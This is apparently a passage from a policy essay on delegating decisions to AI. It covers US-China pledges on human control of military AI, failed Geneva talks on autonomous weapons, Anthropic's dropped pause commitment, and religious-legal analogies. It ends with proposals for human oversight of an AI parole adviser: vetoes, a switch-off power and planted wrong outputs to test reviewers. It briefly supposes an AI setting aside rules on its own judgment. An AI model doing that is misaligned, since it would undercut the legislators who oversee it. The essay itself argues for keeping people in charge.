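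The readout's sentence provides for no inspectors or penalties, so the promise would be worthless if the scores in the table applied. But the scores are probably different for nuclear weapons. Few presidents want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them, and a country that built one might score less than 3 even if its rival refrained. The promise is easy to keep because it rules out little that either side wanted to do.

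It also leaves out the advice a president receives. If an AI reports that missiles will land in ten minutes and the president always believes its warnings, the president controls the launch only in name. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A much more accurate system would raise false alarms less often, but fewer officers would be willing to doubt its warnings.

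Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least on the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent's word "involved" is weak, since it would cover a clerk who presses a button when the screen turns green.

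Two days later, a conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from the viewpoint of a group campaigning for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions.

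The members now have two years to produce a text, and they haven't decided whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that a binding treaty is still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

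RBC-Ukraine, drawing on the Guardian, reports that American delegates in Geneva mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control, but the delegates still held back from a binding treaty. It lists Britain, France, Germany and Japan among the countries that preferred a non-binding text, and adds that some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough. So not everyone who resisted a treaty was hoping to be the only one to delegate. Still, governments were far more willing to affirm human control than to accept a rule that might be enforced against them.

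The majority could write a treaty without the others, as countries did with landmines in 1997. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. Countries can also abandon a fixed rule when a neighbor doesn't follow it.

The AI company Anthropic made a promise that also depended on a measured threshold, though it concerned building AI rather than delegating to it. From 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set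 the pace. It adds that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic was declining to be the player who scores 1. It also claimed that the public would be less safe if a careful company fell behind, a consideration the table leaves out. That may be true, but every company that thinks itself careful can make the same claim, and so can every army. The new policy keeps some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident its competitors are doing the same. This is a reasonable strategy if the company can see what its competitors do.

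Besides facing competition, Anthropic (2026) found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", as it admits in a post explaining the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that they were safe, but passing wasn't enough to show that they were dangerous. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. A parole board might not be so careful, and wisdom about punishment is harder to test than knowledge of biology.

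Rules that can change may change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years, according to the July version's changelog. Some of the changes may be small, but anyone relying on the policy has to keep rereading it.

### Fences and exceptions

Religious lawyers have long dealt with rules that people are tempted to bend. The Mishnah's tractate Avot opens with advice from an ancient assembly that includes making a fence around the Torah, which means adding rules that keep people from getting close to breaking the real ones. For example, the law allows a man to recite the evening Shema, a declaration of faith, until dawn, but the sages told him to do it by midnight so that he wouldn't take a nap and sleep past dawn.

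A legislature could build a fence around the parole board's decisions by letting the AI supply forecasts but forbidding it to recommend a decision. A board that receives recommendations hasn't delegated anything yet, but its members may drift into signing them without checking. The fence guards against this human weakness, and better AI strengthens the case for it, because members will stop checking a system sooner if it is nearly always right.

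The rabbis warned that a fence, a rule added to protect another rule, can do harm. In Genesis, God forbids Adam to eat from a tree, and Eve tells the serpent that they may not even touch it. In a rabbinic retelling, the serpent pushes her against the tree. When she doesn't die, he tells her that eating the fruit won't kill her either. The rabbis conclude that a fence shouldn't be taller than what it protects, or it will fall and crush the plants. A church takes the same risk if it forbids AI to read mammograms as firmly as it forbids AI to launch missiles. Once people see that keeping AI from reading mammograms causes deaths, they may stop believing in the rule about missiles too.

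Qur'an 2:173 forbids carrion and pork but excuses someone driven by necessity to eat them, if he doesn't go too far. Muslim jurists drew from such verses the maxim that necessity makes forbidden things permissible, but only as far as the necessity extends. On a common view, a starving man may eat enough carrion to stay alive and must stop when he finds lawful food. A ban on letting AI choose which patients to treat could work the same way. After an earthquake, a hospital with two doctors and 400 injured people could let an AI choose whom to treat until more doctors arrived.

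An outcome-based critic will ask why preventing 20 errors a year at the parole board doesn't count as a necessity too. Necessity in the jurists' sense doesn't cover ordinary improvements. The starving man has no lawful food, but the prisoners do have lawful judges, even if the AI judges better. War is a harder case. A country that delegates because its enemy has done so is claiming necessity, and during an attack it may be right. But if the enemy's research programme is enough to count as necessity, the exception will be permanent.

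Aquinas calls the virtue for such cases *epikeia*, or equity. Lawmakers write for what usually happens, so following a good law can be wrong in a rare case. In one of his examples, a besieged city has ordered its gates shut, and some of its defenders run back with the enemy behind them. The guards should open the gates, because the order was meant to save the city. But Aquinas adds that only those in authority may decide that a law doesn't apply, unless the danger is too sudden to consult a superior.

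Whether equity permits an exception depends on the rule's purpose. If the legislature reserved parole decisions for people in order to protect prisoners, equity would allow an exception when the AI plainly judges a case better. If it did so because a person owes the prisoner a judgment, the AI's accuracy doesn't justify an exception. Aquinas's point about authority matters in both cases. Under the strong form of the outperformance assumption, the AI would also be the best judge of when the rule shouldn't apply, so it could set aside any rule if its opinion were enough. The AI could propose an exception, but the legislature, or someone it appoints, should have to grant it.

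### Which decisions need a fixed rule?

The usual test for limiting delegation is whether a decision is irreversible, but this covers too much if it means that nobody can undo the harm. A missed cancer can be fatal, so a ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines, like the one in paragraph 198 of Leo's encyclical, might rule out AI that clears mammograms. A better test would be whether people could still change course after a mistake. A clinic can stop using an AI that misses too many cancers, but if an AI's mistake started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to learn from it.

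People should also ask whether they can verify the AI's record. Auditors can count missed cancers, but not mistaken decisions about mercy. They can also count the wrong thing. If AI halves the number of civilians killed in each air strike, but generals order three times as many strikes because each one seems cleaner, total civilian deaths rise by half. According to USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), Leo similarly fears that technology which spares attackers from seeing their victims will make it easier to go to war. He asks for human control of lethal force, a clear chain of responsibility, and a shared international framework. The shared framework fits the lesson of the rivalry game that one country's restraint isn't enough.

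The third test is whether delegation concentrates power. In Exodus 1, Pharaoh orders two midwives, Shiphrah and Puah, to kill every Hebrew boy at birth, but they let the boys live. His plan depended on people who could refuse. A wise AI might also refuse, but a ruler today could retrain it or buy another.

| Decision | Can people change course after a mistake? | Can they verify the AI's record? | Does delegation concentrate power? | Rule |
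|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting mammograms | Yes | Yes | Little | Moves with performance |
| Forecasting who will reoffend | Yes | Partly | Some | Moves with performance |
| Deciding how much punishment is enough | Yes, though not for the prisoner | No | Some | Fixed until people can verify it |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Perhaps never | No | Greatly | Fixed |
| Deciding who may switch the AI off | Perhaps never | No | Greatly | Fixed |

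Benanti would want a fixed rule for every refusal of parole. These tests support a fixed rule for the punishment but not for the forecast. He would have to appeal to a duty if he wanted to reserve the forecast for people as well.

### Keeping authority over a better adviser

Suppose the legislature lets the AI handle everything about parole except deciding how much punishment and risk are acceptable. The AI is now better at its work than anyone on the board, and the legislature wants people to remain in charge.

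The legislature can start by continuing to choose the goals itself. The AI might report that a strict setting would prevent ten assaults a year and keep 60 harmless men in prison, while a milder one would prevent four assaults and keep 15 such men in prison. The legislature picks one, and no score can show that it picked wrongly. Since an adviser can steer people by choosing which options to show them, the legislature should also ask a second system, built by another company, what the first one left out.

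The board would keep a veto. Most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, so a member who rejects the AI's output in a single case should have to name a fact it didn't have. The board also needs the power to switch off the whole system, for example if auditors find that it penalizes prisoners for something the legislature never meant to count.

A prisoner could have mistakes in his file corrected, as the farmers could with their land records. If he says the rule itself is unfair to men like him, he is questioning the ends, and people should hear his case.

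Finally, members would decide cases without the AI at regular intervals, as in the proposal for one week in seven. This would cause some errors, but a board that can no longer work without the system can't credibly threaten to switch it off.

The veto is the arrangement most likely to fail without anyone noticing. Suppose Helen has found a fact the AI lacked and thinks the AI is wrong about a prisoner. If she signs and the AI turns out to be wrong, her colleagues will hardly blame her, because everyone trusted it. If she overrules it and turns out to be wrong, the newspapers will print her name. Say the first outcome does her 1 unit of harm and the second does her 10. If the chance that the AI is wrong is *r*, her expected harm is *r* from signing and 10(1 − *r*) from overruling. She protects herself by signing unless *r* is above 10/11, or about 91%, so she will sign even when she is 80%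 sure the AI is mistaken.

If every member reasons like this, the board has delegated its decisions. It still has the legal power to refuse, just as the British monarch may withhold assent from a bill passed by Parliament. But no monarch has done so since Queen Anne in 1708, and nobody thinks the monarch decides what becomes law.

The board could make the veto safer for members to use by judging them on all their decisions, so that signing a bad output counts against them as much as rejecting a good one. But a veto might also go unused because the AI is always right, and the board needs a way to tell whether that is the reason. Airport staff who check X-ray images almost never see a weapon, so some airports insert fake images of weapons to check that the staff are still looking. A supervisor could likewise add a plainly wrong output to those the board reviews each month and, if members signed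 it, stop the order before it took effect. If members signed eleven of the twelve planted outputs in a year, the legislature would know that they had stopped deciding.
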